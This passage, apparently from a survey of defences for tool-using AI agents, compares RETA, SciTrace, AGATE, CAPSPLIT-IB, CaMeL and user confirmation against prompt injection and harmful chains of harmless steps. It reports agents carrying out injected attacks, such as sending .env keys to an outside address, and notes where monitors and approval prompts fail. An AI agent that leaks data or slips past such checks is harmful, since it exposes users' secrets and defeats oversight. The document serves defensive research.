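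RETA, a method from He and colleagues, trains the agent's own model to make a similar judgement. After each tool result, the model reasons about whether its next action follows from the user's task. During training, an automated attacker earns a higher reward for finding new kinds of attack than for repeating old ones. Across six kinds of adaptive attack on AgentDojo, the average success rate was 2.92% against one model and 3.75% against the other, and no kind of attack reached 10%.

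RETA's question suits harmful combinations well, because posting a key does not follow from a request to post "pass". It is less clearly useful for the sales report, because the user asked for the report to be sent with its attachment. The training also used injected tasks, so it is uncertain whether the model would notice when it is carrying out the user's own task carelessly.

Other guards check the entire sequence of actions. *SciTrace* (2026) does this for agents that do scientific work, where several permissible steps can add up to a dangerous procedure. Its verifier checks the full chain of tool calls, and the system passes warnings from early stages to later ones. It detected 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that single-step monitors had missed, which is direct evidence that checking the whole run helps, although about a fifth still got through. The tasks came from a benchmark of scientific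 hazards, which may be easier to recognise than a customer list in the wrong email.

Researchers have begun to build tests for such guards. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes two, TraceSafe and ATBench, that score complete records of tool use and include risks that emerge only across several steps. TraceSafe applies existing guards to these records. A guard that checks finished runs can help investigators, but it can prevent a leak only if the harness also runs it before the message goes out.

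Models may also be worst at recognising harm when it looks like routine work. In tests without AGATE, agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks when the text made the attack fairly plain, and 23 of 52 when it used ordinary business wording. They refused 24 times in the first group and nine times in the second. The groups contained different scenarios, so wording may not explain all of the difference, but harmful combinations nearly always look routine. In SkillInject, most of the models that judged skills also failed to apply a policy that settled the matter.

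### Asking the user

The harness can also request confirmation from the user. Wang and colleagues suggest doing this whenever data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated skill with network access, which would cover the key loader and the web sender. The user may also know things that no text contains, such as whether a partner is entitled to a customer list.

A useful question has to show what makes the action risky. In the key leak, the task requires a web request, so asking "Allow a web request?" would not help the user. Asking "Send three values from .env to this address?" probably would, and provenance tracking can supply those details, so the two defences work well together. In the sales report example, the question to the colleague should likewise include the recipient's address and the name of the attachment.

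Frequent confirmation requests may lead people to approve without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Its user would see a harmful request about once every 20 days, after approving nearly 1,000 harmless ones. Many users would presumably stop reading long before then, or choose "always allow", which stops the requests.

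Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested how people respond to such prompts, so the share of harmful combinations that users would catch is unknown. It may be low, because a high proportion of pattern matches are false alarms.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it examines | Reported result | Cost to useful work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReact's checker | Capabilities of all installed skills | 18.2% of pattern matches were real | Many false alarms and mistaken blocks | Requests, memory and the data itself |
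| Composite scanner | Connections between installed skills | Caught 665 of 668 risky sets, with 9 false alarms in 657 | Model queries, and extra prompts after some fixes | Requests, memory and the data itself |
| CAPSPLIT-IB | Untrusted content, private data and destination | Attack success fell from 27.03% to 1.18% | Low, by the paper's account | Possibly leaks without untrusted content |
| AGATE | Source, destination and approval of each call | Target call made in 2 of 12 scenarios, against 12 of 12 on another platform | Denials in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios | Rewritten data and unobserved routes |
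| CaMeL | A plan made from the request | No result for skills | Hard to combine with skills | Harmful combinations within the plan |
| RETA | Whether the next action follows from the request | Average attack success of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models | Most tasks still completed | Careless versions of the user's own task |
| *SciTrace* | The full sequence of tool calls | Caught 78.8% of sequences that single-step monitors missed | More checking during the run | About a fifth of those sequences |
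| User confirmation | The action as the prompt describes it | No test of combinations | Interruptions | Habitual approval |

These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. CAPSPLIT-IB's 1.18% is the rate at which attacks succeeded, while the scanner's nine false alarms and three misses came from scanning sets of skills that no agent ran during the test. RETA was tested against attackers who adapted to it, which is a harder test than a fixed benchmark. AGATE's two figures come from different platforms.

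Many of the tests also measure resistance to prompt injection rather than to harmful combinations of harmless parts. Only the two installation checks have results for sets of skills that contain no attacker's text, and neither result shows how often the check would prevent harm in a real run. The defences that act during the run have the information needed to stop an accidental leak, but their best results so far are against attacks that begin with a hostile instruction.
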